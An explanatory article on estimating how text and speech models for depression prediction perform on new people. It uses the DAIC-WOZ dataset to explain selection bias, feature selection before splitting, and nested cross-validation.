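# Nested cross-validation and other ways to estimate how text and speech models will perform in mental health prediction

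## What does it mean to estimate how a mental health model will do on new people?

Researchers train machine-learning models to predict depression, psychosis risk and other mental health conditions from what people say or write. They build each model with data from people whose condition they already know, usually a few dozen to a few hundred, and then want to know how often it will be right about new people. They can't observe this in advance, so they estimate it by setting aside some of their data, building the model on the rest and counting its mistakes on the data they set aside. A validation scheme is a rule for dividing data into parts for training, tuning and testing. Nested cross-validation, one of the more elaborate schemes, repeats all the tuning inside each training portion. A simpler scheme can give a very different accuracy on the same data.

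### From an interview to a prediction

Much of the published work on depression uses DAIC-WOZ. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* describes it as 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes between a participant and Ellie, an animated interviewer that a person in another room controls. Each session includes audio, a transcript, facial measurements and the participant's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that 56 participants count as depressed by the usual cut-off and 133 do not. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) gives the official split as 107 sessions for training, 35 for development, which are used for tuning, and 47 for testing.

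The PHQ-8 is a self-report screening questionnaire about how often each of eight problems has occurred over two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more counts as depressed, as *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024) sets out. This yes-or-no value is the label a model has to predict. It is not a diagnosis, as *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) states explicitly. According to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the depressed/not-depressed flag in the distributed files disagrees with the ten-or-more rule for one of the 189 participants.

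Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, processed these interviews in a fairly typical way. They extracted the participant's speech and turned it into features, numbers that each describe one property of the speech or the words. Some features are acoustic, such as pitch, loudness, pauses, and shimmer (how much loudness varies from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next). Others come from the transcript, such as word counts, the share of pronouns, and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). The researchers also used pretrained neural networks, including Sentence-BERT, which converts a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They used the embeddings to estimate how coherent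 a person's speech is.

This gave 82 features, which the team condensed to one set of values per participant. The team then trained XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the label from those values. Given a new person's features, a model of this kind returns a probability of depression, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no.

Training fits the algorithm's internal numbers (here, where each tree splits) to data from people with known labels. A hyperparameter is a setting that a researcher or an automatic search has to choose because training does not learn it, such as the number of trees or the strength of a penalty on complicated models. Model selection is any choice based on comparing scores, whether among features, algorithms, hyperparameters or prompts for a large language model. Testing means scoring the model's predictions against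 known labels. Out-of-sample performance is how well the model predicts for people whose data played no part in building it, including training and selection.

A validation scheme produces an estimate of that performance, and the estimate can miss in two ways. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, separate its variance, the scatter it would show over fresh samples and fresh divisions of the data, from its bias:

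bias = (average estimate over many such repetitions) − (true out-of-sample performance)

Bias is the average difference between estimated and true performance (estimated minus true) over many repetitions of a study. For a score where higher is better, a positive bias is optimistic. A single estimate can also be too high by chance, and a research team that runs its study only once can't separate the effect of chance from bias.

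The word "new" also needs defining, because its meaning depends on how the model will be used. A model that follows the same patients over months may legitimately be trained on their earlier recordings, whereas a screening model is used on people who were not in its training data. Baygin and colleagues insist that whatever will be new when the model is in use must also be new in the test.

### Few people, thousands of features

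Performance estimates in this field can easily mislead because datasets often have few patients and many features. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) describes clinical speech databases with tens or hundreds of patients and a few minutes of speech from each, from which scientists extract hundreds to thousands of features. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions one widely used set of more than 6,000 acoustic parameters. If none of 6,000 features were related to depression, about 300 would still differ significantly between depressed and non-depressed participants by chance at the conventional 5% level, and a search for useful features would select them.

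Berisha and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example from mild cognitive impairment, not mental health. If only the type-token ratio matters, a modest number of speakers covers the range from low to high fairly densely. If lexical density (a measure of how much information the words convey) matters too, the same speakers have to cover a square. With each range divided into ten intervals, there are 100 cells to fill instead of 10, and with six features there are a million. Most cells then contain no speakers, and Berisha and colleagues call these empty regions blind spots. Two models can do equally well on every speaker in the dataset and give opposite answers throughout a blind spot, where there are no data to show which is right.

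Small samples also make the score unstable. Berisha and colleagues cite an experiment by Flint and colleagues, who predicted major depression from brain scans (again, not speech) using 48 analysis pipelines and test sets of different sizes. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% with 100 people in the test set, and from 35% to 95% with 20. A team that gets 95% by chance will be badly misled about its model's accuracy, even if it made no mistakes.

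Language data add a complication of their own, because they tend to come in many pieces per person: answers, segments of audio, social media posts. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* the researchers cut DAIC-WOZ into 6,545 segments, about 35 per participant. That looks like thousands of examples, but only 189 people and 189 labels stand behind them. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for how many independent observations such a dataset is worth:

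N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of pieces, m the average number per person and ρ the correlation between pieces from the same person. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, which uses brain-wave recordings, 600 pieces from 30 people with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 48 independent observations. Since researchers rarely know ρ precisely, they advise using the number of people as the sample size. Pieces from one person can also end up in both the training and the test data, an error known as speaker overlap. A participant-level split prevents this by keeping everything from one person in the same set.

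### The common validation schemes

The schemes differ in what researchers hold back, and from which step they hold it back.

| Scheme | Data held back | Held back from | Test scores that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the training data | None | Nothing | One, from the same people the model learned from |
| Holdout | One part, often 20% | Training; also selection, if nobody uses the test set to choose | One |
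| Train-validation-test split | A validation part and a test part | Validation part: training only. Test part: training and selection | One (validation scores serve only to choose) |
| k-fold cross-validation | Each of k parts in turn | Training in that round; also selection, if no choice draws on the held-back part | k, usually averaged |
| Leave-one-out | Each single record in turn | As for k-fold | One result per record, pooled into one score |
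| Leave-one-subject-out | All records of one person in turn | As for k-fold | One result per person, pooled or averaged |
| Nested cross-validation | Each outer part in turn; within the remainder, each inner part in turn | Outer part: training and selection. Inner part: training only | One per outer part, usually averaged (inner scores serve only to choose) |

*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026), for instance, used a holdout, randomly assigning 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing, with each participant in only one of the two sets. In *AVEC 2016*, Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) set up a public competition on DAIC-WOZ with a three-way split. For their baseline model, they chose the hyperparameters that did best on the development set, then computed the test score with those settings.

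Leave-one-out and leave-one-subject-out are easy to confuse, but they are the same only when each person contributes a single record. If each person contributes 35 segments, leaving out one segment keeps that person's other 34 in the training data, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will do on new people.

### Why the name of a scheme is not enough

Published scores are hard to interpret for the conditional entries in the table, because authors use the same names whether or not they selected on the test data. Baygin and colleagues define k-fold cross-validation as refitting the complete procedure, including feature selection, without the held-back part. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) uses "K-fold" for a procedure in which the researcher selects features and tunes parameters on all the data before holding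 parts back for testing. Both usages are common, so "we used 10-fold cross-validation" could mean either. Flat cross-validation uses one round of cross-validation both to select the model and to produce its reported score, though authors seldom use that label for their own work.

The term "holdout" is also ambiguous. Vabalas and colleagues use their equivalent term, "train/test split," only when the researcher sets aside a portion of the data before developing anything. Berisha and colleagues say that developers usually select the final model and feature set on "a held-out test set" and then take the resulting accuracy as an estimate of performance after deployment. In that case, the test set was used to select the model, even though it was not used to train it.

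Even with the official DAIC-WOZ split, papers can report scores on different sets of people. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, the researchers tuned their decision threshold on the development sessions and had 45 separate test sessions. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) reports performance on the 35 development participants because the test labels were unavailable. The model was not trained on those 35 people, but the score is a fair estimate of performance on new people only if nobody tuned on them. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns more broadly that two papers can report similar-looking scores from incompatible splits.

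Nested cross-validation may not cover every choice made in a study. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of cognition from speech, ran nested cross-validation on several algorithms, picked the best one by its outer scores and reported only that one for the development data. This choice of algorithm was outside the nesting. The study then retrained the chosen model and scored it on a separate holdout that had not been used to make the choice.

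### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and R²

For a yes-or-no label such as depression, every score starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are depressed people the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are depressed people it misses. True negatives (TN) are non-depressed people it does not flag, and false positives (FP) are non-depressed people it flags.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / everyone
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of depressed people whom the model finds
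- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-depressed people whom it clears
- Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a rule whose predictions don't depend on the person being assessed and 1 for a perfect rule. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same information on a different scale.

Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other, as is normal outside the laboratory. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, found that 13.1% of people aged 12 and over in the United States scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about suicidal thoughts. If 130 of 1,000 people are positive, a rule that labels everyone healthy is right about 870 of them. Its accuracy is 87%, but its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 100% and its J is 0. A model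 with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each correctly classifies 104 of the 130 positive people and 696 of the 870 healthy people. Its accuracy is 80%, seven points lower than the rule's, although its J is 0.6. The model also flags 174 healthy people, so only 37% of its positive results are right, which J does not show. In a study that recruits equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, the model's accuracy would still be 80%, but the rule's would be only 50%.

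Lyberatos and colleagues report an accuracy of 66% on DAIC-WOZ, where labeling everyone as not depressed would be correct for 133 of 189 people, or 70%. Their model may still have picked up some signs of depression. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed one, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Sensitivity is just as hard to interpret without specificity. The audio baseline of Valstar and colleagues found 89% of the depressed people in the test set, but its specificity was 42%, so J was only 0.31. On the development set, where they had tuned it, J was 0.40. A drop like this is expected after tuning, but J for their video baseline rose from 0.36 on the development set to 0.57 on the test set. With so few depressed people in each set, chance can easily outweigh the effect of tuning.

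Some models predict the questionnaire total itself, and for these researchers often report R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A perfect model gets an R² of 1, a model that always guesses the mean gets 0, and a model with larger errors than that gets a negative value. Many people think of R² as a number between 0 and 1 because ordinary linear regression with an intercept cannot do worse than the mean on its own training data, but it can on new people. Valstar and colleagues report that always guessing the mean PHQ-8 score gives a root mean square error of 5.73 points, whereas their audio baseline had an error of 6.74 on the development set. That implies an R² of about 1 − 6.74²/5.73² = −0.38, which is approximate because the 5.73 covers the training and development sets together. The squared correlation between predicted and actual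 scores is also called R², but it can never be negative, and it does not penalise a model whose predictions are all ten points too high.

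## Why does choosing and scoring a model on the same data inflate the score?

A model's score on a few dozen people is partly luck. If a team tries several models on the same people and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep one that was lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new people. If the team then reports that score as the model's performance, the estimate tends to be too high. This is called selection bias, and it can arise even when each model's score, taken alone, is a fair estimate.

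### Why the highest score is too high on average

Write μᵢ for the true accuracy of candidate i and mᵢ for its score on the data at hand:

mᵢ = μᵢ + noiseᵢ

Suppose the noise averages zero over many repetitions of the study, so that each score is right on average. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, give a short proof that the best score is nevertheless biased. They write it for errors, where lower is better. For accuracy it becomes:

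E[max(m₁, …, mₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ)

Here E means the average over repetitions. Tsamardinos and colleagues derive the result from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages, but it can also be shown more directly. Call the truly best candidate b. Because b is one of the candidates, the highest score in each repetition is at least as high as b's score. The average highest score is therefore at least as high as b's average score, which is μ_b. The two averages are equal only if no other candidate ever scores higher than b.

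When another candidate beats b, the team adopts a model whose true accuracy is no higher than b's and may well be lower. The gap between the chosen model's reported score and its true accuracy is therefore at least as large as the inequality implies.

### Twenty useless models and 60 people

Take 60 people, half of them depressed, and 20 candidate models whose predictions have nothing to do with depression or with each other. Every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the truth, is:

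√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is about 1.87 on average. The winning model's average score is therefore:

0.50 + 1.87 × 0.065 ≈ 0.62

The team reports 62% for a model that does no better than a coin. With 600 people the standard error falls to 0.020 and the winner scores about 54%. The same calculation gives the average winning score for other numbers of useless, independent candidates:

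| Candidates compared | 60 people | 200 people | 600 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 20 | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| 100 | 66% | 59% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 61% | 57% |

Using data from four times as many people halves the inflation. Adding candidates raises it slowly. Twenty candidates produce 12 points of inflation, and doubling that would take roughly 6,000 candidates. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, found that the expected best score climbs quickly up to about ten candidates and then more slowly. They approximate the expected maximum of K standard normal values by Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. For 20 candidates this gives 1.96, a little above the exact 1.87, because they chose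 a conservative constant for the formula.

Tsamardinos and colleagues compare the problem to multiple hypothesis testing, and credit Jensen and Cohen with first describing it in machine learning. In the example with 60 people, a useless model gets 37 or more right (62%) about 4.6% of the time, so a team that had planned to test only one model could call 37 correct answers significant at the conventional 5% level. With 20 independent useless models, the chance that at least one of them reaches 37 is 1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰, or about 61%. The standard statistical corrections for this require the number of tests, so readers can't apply them when a paper reports only the best model's accuracy.

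### Similar candidates and clear winners

Real candidates are seldom independent. Twenty strengths of the same penalty will produce the same prediction for most people, so their scores rise and fall together. Noise that all candidates share doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages out over repetitions. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the 12 points in the example become about 4, roughly what two independent candidates would produce. Choosing among twenty unrelated sets of features is much riskier because their scores are less correlated.

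The bias also shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the effect for a choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. When their true values are two standard errors apart, the average overestimate drops to 0.21 standard errors and the best option wins 92% of the time. With 60 people, two standard errors is about 13 points of accuracy, a large difference to expect between two settings of one algorithm.

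*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) shows roughly how much selection inflates scores in ordinary tuning. It reanalyses 14,400 searches on ten general-purpose classification datasets, each search trying 500 random settings. The paper's fitted estimates for a penalised linear model with 500 records show the winning setting's validation accuracy about 3 percentage points above its test accuracy when validation used a single 20% holdout. Five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap to about 1 point, and repeating it five times reduced it to about 0.2. For XGBoost, all three gaps were about 1.2 points larger.

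For 500 useless, independent candidates scored on 500 people, the calculation above gives an expected gap of almost 7 points. The actual gaps are presumably smaller mainly because many of the settings resembled each other and some were truly better. Retraining on all 500 records before the test also helped the final models. The bias is larger in smaller datasets. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite their earlier work on real datasets, where the bias in AUC was often 5 to 10% with fewer than 100 records.

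### Tuning on the folds that supply the score

Researchers introduce selection bias in three main ways: by tuning hyperparameters on the same folds whose score they report, by using all the data to select features before splitting it, and by choosing a model by hand after looking at test results.

Flat cross-validation tunes a model's settings on the same folds used to report its score. The chosen setting therefore depends on the results from all the folds. This is easy to miss because, in each round, the model's weights are learned only from the folds not being scored. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) describes choosing the setting as additional training outside the cross-validation loop.

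Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this inflation on 13 benchmark datasets, most of them unrelated to health. They used kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new case by its similarity to the training cases, with two hyperparameters to tune. In one version, they tuned once on all the data and then ran 10-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed. In the other, they tuned afresh within each fold. Tuning once on all the data gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets. The difference was usually less than one percentage point, and the largest was 1.2 points, on a breast cancer dataset (26.3% against 27.5%).

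These numbers are small, but the training sets had 140 to 1,300 cases and there were only two settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot point out that competing algorithms often differ by no more than this, so the bias can change which one appears best. They tested a shortcut that many earlier studies had used with these benchmarks. It takes the median of the settings found on the first five training sets and applies it throughout. When they evaluated kernel ridge regression this way and two rival methods properly, kernel ridge regression was significantly better. When they evaluated all three properly, they detected no difference. Using the shortcut for every method didn't make the comparison fair, because it inflated kernel ridge regression's score more than its rivals' scores.

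### Selecting features before splitting

A team with thousands of speech features may keep the few that differ most between depressed and non-depressed participants before dividing the data for cross-validation. The team has then already used data from the people in each test fold to choose the features.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how large this inflation can be. Like many speech datasets, their cancer dataset had far more features than samples, with 2,000 genes measured in 62 tissue samples (40 tumour and 22 normal). They shuffled the labels at random 20 times, so that the genes carried no information about them. When they selected genes on all 62 samples and then ran leave-one-out cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they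 repeated the selection within each round of 10-fold cross-validation, the error was between 40 and 45%. Guessing should give this result here because, with unequal classes, a rule that guesses "tumour" more often than "normal" is wrong less than half the time.

The bias was smaller with the true labels, because some genes do differ between tumours and normal tissue. With one standard classifier, the uncorrected error was 6.5% using three genes, while the corrected error levelled off at about 15% with more than seven genes. On a leukaemia dataset, the uncorrected error was zero and the corrected error was about 5%.

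When there are many features, this is usually the worst of the three errors, because the chance differences in the selected features add up. Suppose a team has 60 people and 6,000 features, all useless and unrelated to each other, and keeps the ten that best separate the two groups. By chance alone, each of the ten will differ between the groups by nearly 0.9 standard deviations. A rule that adds them up, reversing the sign of those that are lower in depressed people, will classify roughly 90% of the 60 people correctly, whereas the best of 20 useless models reached only 62%. The team is choosing from more than 10³¹ possible sets of ten features, though no search tries them all. If it had only ten features to start with, chance would inflate the score far less.

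Cross-validation run after feature selection can't detect this inflation. Each round refits the weights, but the features were already chosen using data from the people it holds out. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that this resampling leaves out the variation in the selection process and so cannot measure its effect. Varma and Simon consider the resulting estimate not much better than one from testing on the training data.

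### Choosing by hand after looking at the test results

Researchers can select a model by hand, without a search program. Varma and Simon give the example of shrunken centroids, a method for classifying tissue by gene activity. The researchers who introduced it varied one parameter and chose a value that gave a low error both in cross-validation and on the test set. Varma and Simon object that this made the test set part of the training process. Cawley and Talbot describe a more casual version, where researchers choose hyperparameters in a "preliminary study" of all the data, often interactively, and then split the same data for a formal evaluation.

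In speech research, a researcher might check the test score, drop a group of acoustic features, check the score again, move the decision threshold and then reword a language model's prompt. Each change creates another candidate. Because no program counts these candidates, the team may believe that it compared three models when it compared 40, and it then cannot use the table above or a formal correction to work out how large the bias is.

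The decisions also build on each other, so a bias that is negligible for one decision can become substantial over a sequence of them. McLatchie and Vehtari studied this in forward search, which adds one feature at a time and keeps the one that scores best. A researcher who adjusts a model by hand does something similar, but less systematically. Mathai, Chen and Kirchmair (2019), in *Validation strategies for target prediction methods*, warn of the same problem in drug research, where repeatedly building models against one test set fits them to its peculiarities. This can also happen when different research teams all work on the same public dataset.

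The size of this bias depends on how many times the researcher checks scores on the test set and how many people are in it. Checking twice on a test set of 600 people will hardly matter, but checking 50 times on a test set of 47, the size of the official DAIC-WOZ test set, could matter a great deal.

### How this differs from overfitting a model's weights

Overfitting usually means that a flexible model adjusts its weights to chance patterns in the training data and then does worse on other people. Held-out data reveal this because the model was not trained on them. Selection bias arises when the researcher or the search program adjusts the settings to chance patterns in the held-out data. This can inflate the score of even a model with very few weights, and detecting it requires data from people who were not used for training or selection.

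Cawley and Talbot demonstrated overfitting at this second level on artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout tuning, while the true error fell for about the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

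McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish two kinds of harm that selection can do. Selection-induced bias is the gap between the chosen model's score and its true performance. Overfitting in selection means that the chosen model is appreciably worse than the best one available. The two need not occur together. In the example with 20 useless models, the score is 12 points too high, but the chosen model is no worse than the other 19.

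On Cawley and Talbot's heart disease benchmark, the version of their classifier that scored better during tuning did worse on test data. The basic version has two hyperparameters. A more flexible version has a separate scaling setting for each of the 13 features, which makes 14 hyperparameters. The flexible version can reproduce the basic one exactly, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. It did better on the cross-validation criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its error on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the basic version. Across the 13 datasets, the flexible version was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on most.

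Tuning does not usually end in such failures. Schneider and colleagues pooled several large collections of tuning runs and excluded those in which tuning never noticeably improved the test result. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final setting did as well on test data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried. More data and repeated cross-validation made such losses rarer and smaller. Both also make the selection score less noisy, and Cawley and Talbot consider low noise at least as important as lack of bias for choosing a model well.

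### Why plain k-fold is sound when nothing was selected

A researcher who fixes the features, algorithm and hyperparameters in advance, runs k-fold cross-validation once and reports the result has not chosen the best of several scores. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) explains that the cross-validation error for a fixed setting estimates the expected test error, whereas the lowest error over many settings is a biased estimate. Default settings count as fixed only if the researcher would have kept them whatever the score.

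Tsamardinos and colleagues explain that plain k-fold cross-validation estimates how well a method does on average when it trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, which is 54 of 60 people with ten folds. Each round trains a different model, and the researcher trains the final model separately on all the data. Since most methods improve with more data, the score tends to be slightly too low for the final model.

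In unusual cases, cross-validation underestimates accuracy. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe a rule that always predicts the majority class of its training data, applied to 50 positive and 50 negative cases. Leaving out one case puts its class in the minority, so the rule predicts the other class and gets every case wrong. The leave-one-out estimate of accuracy is then 0% instead of 50%. Folds with the same mix of classes as the full dataset avoid this.

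Few studies of speech and mental health can choose all their features and settings in advance, because nobody knows beforehand which will work. Tsamardinos and colleagues offer a statistical correction for the selected model's score. Varma and Simon propose treating the search as part of the training method. Like a simple algorithm, an automatic search takes in a dataset and returns one finished model, so a researcher can cross-validate the whole search, provided that it starts again in every round without data from the held-out people.

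## How does nested cross-validation work, and what does its score describe?

Nested cross-validation uses two loops to test the whole process of choosing a model. The inner loop is an ordinary cross-validation that compares candidate models and picks one. The outer loop holds some people out, runs the inner loop on everyone else, and scores the chosen model on the people held out. Those people had no influence on the choice, so the score is free of selection bias.

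### The algorithm, step by step

The researcher first fixes a list of candidates, the number of folds and the score that decides which candidate wins. A candidate is a complete recipe, such as "keep the 50 features that best separate the groups, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty of 0.1". The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Divide the participants into outer folds, with all of one person's data in the same fold.
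2. Set one outer fold aside as the test set. The remaining folds are the outer training set.
3. Divide the outer training set into inner folds.
4. Train each candidate on all the inner folds but one and score it on the one left out. Repeat until every inner fold has had its turn, then average each candidate's scores.
5. Pick the candidate with the best average.
6. Train that candidate again on the whole outer training set.
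7. Score the resulting model once on the outer test fold.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every outer fold and average the outer scores. This average is the estimate.
9. To build the model for actual use, run steps 3 to 6 on all the participants.

With 100 participants, 5 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 20 candidates, each outer fold has 20 people, which leaves 80 for the outer training set. The inner loop divides those 80 into folds of 16, so it trains each candidate on 64 people at a time.

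| Stage | People trained on | People scored | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates within the outer training sets | 64 | 16 | 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 |
| Retraining the winner for each outer fold | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Comparing candidates on all participants | 80 | 20 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Training the final model | 100 | None | 1 |

Nested cross-validation uses 505 fits to estimate how good the final model is likely to be and a separate 101 to build it. Flat cross-validation runs only those 101 fits and uses them both to build the model and to score it.

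### From Stone to Krstajic

Nested cross-validation is about as old as cross-validation itself. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who in 1974 was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Stone called nested cross-validation "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

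Many researchers nevertheless kept reporting the score they had used to choose a model. Varma and Simon revived the nested procedure in 2006 for gene activity data.

Krstajic and colleagues wrote out the full nested cross-validation algorithm and added repetition. Working in drug chemistry, they predicted the properties of compounds from their structure, using 10 outer and 10 inner folds with 50 random divisions at each level. They warn against the mistakes that lead to selection bias, and also against relying on a single random division to choose a model or report a nested score. On a set of about 80 compounds, the 50 nested runs gave error rates from roughly 13% to 23%, although only the random division into folds differed between runs.

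In older papers, "double cross-validation" can mean two different things. Stone used it for a way of selecting a model, in which one loop chooses the number of features and another tunes the settings. Others have used it for nested cross-validation. A paper that reports double cross-validation may therefore have used both loops for selection and set aside no data for an unbiased score.

### What the outer score describes

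In the example, the five outer scores come from five different models, each trained on 80 people and possibly with different settings. The team will use none of these models. The average score estimates how well this model-building procedure works when a team runs the search on 80 people from the same population and applies the selected model to someone new.

Krstajic and colleagues call the result a P-estimate, where P stands for the protocol: the grid of settings, the number of folds and the number of repeats. They imagine two teams with the same data and the same algorithm. One tries three values of a setting and the other tries seventeen, but both choose the same value, and therefore the same model. Their nested scores will still generally differ, because in some outer folds the wider search will pick a value that the narrower one never tried. A nested score is therefore hard to interpret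 without a description of what the search covered.

Nested cross-validation does not test the final model. Its score is still a reasonable forecast for that model, which comes from the same procedure as the models that were tested, but the final model may perform better or worse than the procedure's average. Finding out which requires testing it on new people.

Like a plain k-fold score, the forecast tends to be slightly pessimistic: the outer models learn from 80 people and the final model from 100. (The inner loop also picks the settings that work best with 64 people, and a model trained on 80 may need a weaker penalty.) How much this matters depends on how quickly performance is still improving at that sample size. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, trained models to predict questionnaire scores from people's written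 or selected words, and repeated the training with samples of different sizes. The measure was the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| People in the training sample | Largest gap from the correlation with all 963 people |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 0.03 |

These gaps reflect chance variation as well as sample size. Even so, a model trained on 80 people could perform noticeably worse than one trained on 100. Ten-fold cross-validation on 963 people trains each model on about 867, and those models should perform almost as well as one trained on all 963. A team with 100 people can reduce the loss in performance by using ten outer folds, which train on 90 people each but require 1,010 fits instead of 505.

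Gu and colleagues also preregistered their final models, recruited 145 new people more than three years later, and compared the new correlations with the cross-validated ones. Across 16 pairings of a response format with a questionnaire, the new correlations were 0.02 higher on average, with differences from −0.03 to +0.08. Cross-validation's pessimism would also make the new correlations higher, but probably by less than this with 867 people in training. A correlation of 0.7 measured on 145 people has a standard error of about 0.04, and the 16 comparisons used the same people, so chance is enough to explain the difference. Either way, the cross-validated scores were not noticeably too high.

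### What disagreement between folds reveals

The search often selects different settings in different outer folds. In the example, any two outer training sets share 60 of their 80 people, so if the selected settings differ greatly, replacing the other 20 people is enough to change the result.

It is often harmless for the selected settings to differ between folds. Krstajic and colleagues repeated the selection step 50 times on one set of 322 compounds, changing only the random division. Their method condenses the features into a small number of components, and the selected number ranged from 10 to 15, most often 13. Neighbouring values usually give similar predictions. It is more worrying if the selected penalty is almost zero in one fold and the strongest on the list in another. Either the penalty hardly affects the predictions, in which case the candidates' inner scores will be nearly equal,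 or the dataset has too few people to choose the penalty reliably.

Disagreement between the outer scores is harder to interpret, because each score comes from few people. If the true accuracy is 70%, a score from 20 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Across five such folds, the best and worst scores will differ by about 24 points on average by chance alone. A team that sees fold accuracies ranging from 58% to 82% therefore learns very little about whether its procedure is stable.

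When the folds choose different features, the results mainly become harder to interpret. Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2023), in *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*, compared validation schemes on recordings from 136 women with a voice disorder and 136 without, using 48 features. The study did not examine mental health. They repeated each analysis 500 times, dividing the data randomly each time. With a single holdout, even the first feature selected changed from run to run, so a researcher who ran the analysis once could have based a theory of the disorder on a feature selected only because of how the data happened to be split. Nested ten-fold cross-validation gave the most consistent selections.

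Ghasemzadeh and colleagues had to turn ten sets of features into one, and kept the set that occurred together most often across the outer folds. This rule is reasonable, but the outer scores don't test it, because each score is for the set selected in that fold. This makes a negligible difference if the selected sets are nearly the same. If they aren't, the final set may have been tested in few of the folds. Running the inner loop again on everyone, as in step 9, avoids the problem because the final model then comes from the procedure that the outer loop scored.

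### Which steps belong inside the loop

Every step of training has to use only the training portion, and training a text or speech model involves much more than fitting the classifier. In the example, the team has to repeat the following steps on each group of 64 people in the inner loop and each group of 80 in the outer loop.

| Step | What the training portion alone should determine | What happens if the team uses everyone |
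|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and word weights | Which words count as features, and how much weight rare words get | Test participants' texts affect the features |
| Topic model | Which words form a topic | The topics partly fit the test texts |
| Scaling | The mean and spread of each feature | Test participants shift the scale |
| Imputation | The values that fill gaps in the data | Test values help to fill gaps in the training data |
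| Oversampling | The extra copies or synthetic cases of the smaller group | Copies of test participants enter the training data |
| Feature selection | Which features to keep | Features fit chance patterns in the test labels |
| Choice of encoder layer | Which layer's embeddings predict best | The winning layer's score is too high |
| Fine-tuning | The encoder's adjusted weights | The encoder learns from test participants |
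| Early stopping | When to stop training | Training stops when the test score happens to peak |
| Decision threshold | The cut-off between "depressed" and "not depressed" | Sensitivity and specificity look too good |
| Prompt wording | The wording, and any example cases in the prompt | The winning prompt's score is too high |

An encoder here is a pretrained network that turns text or audio into embeddings. Each of its stacked layers produces its own version of the embedding. Fine-tuning means training the encoder further on the study's own data.

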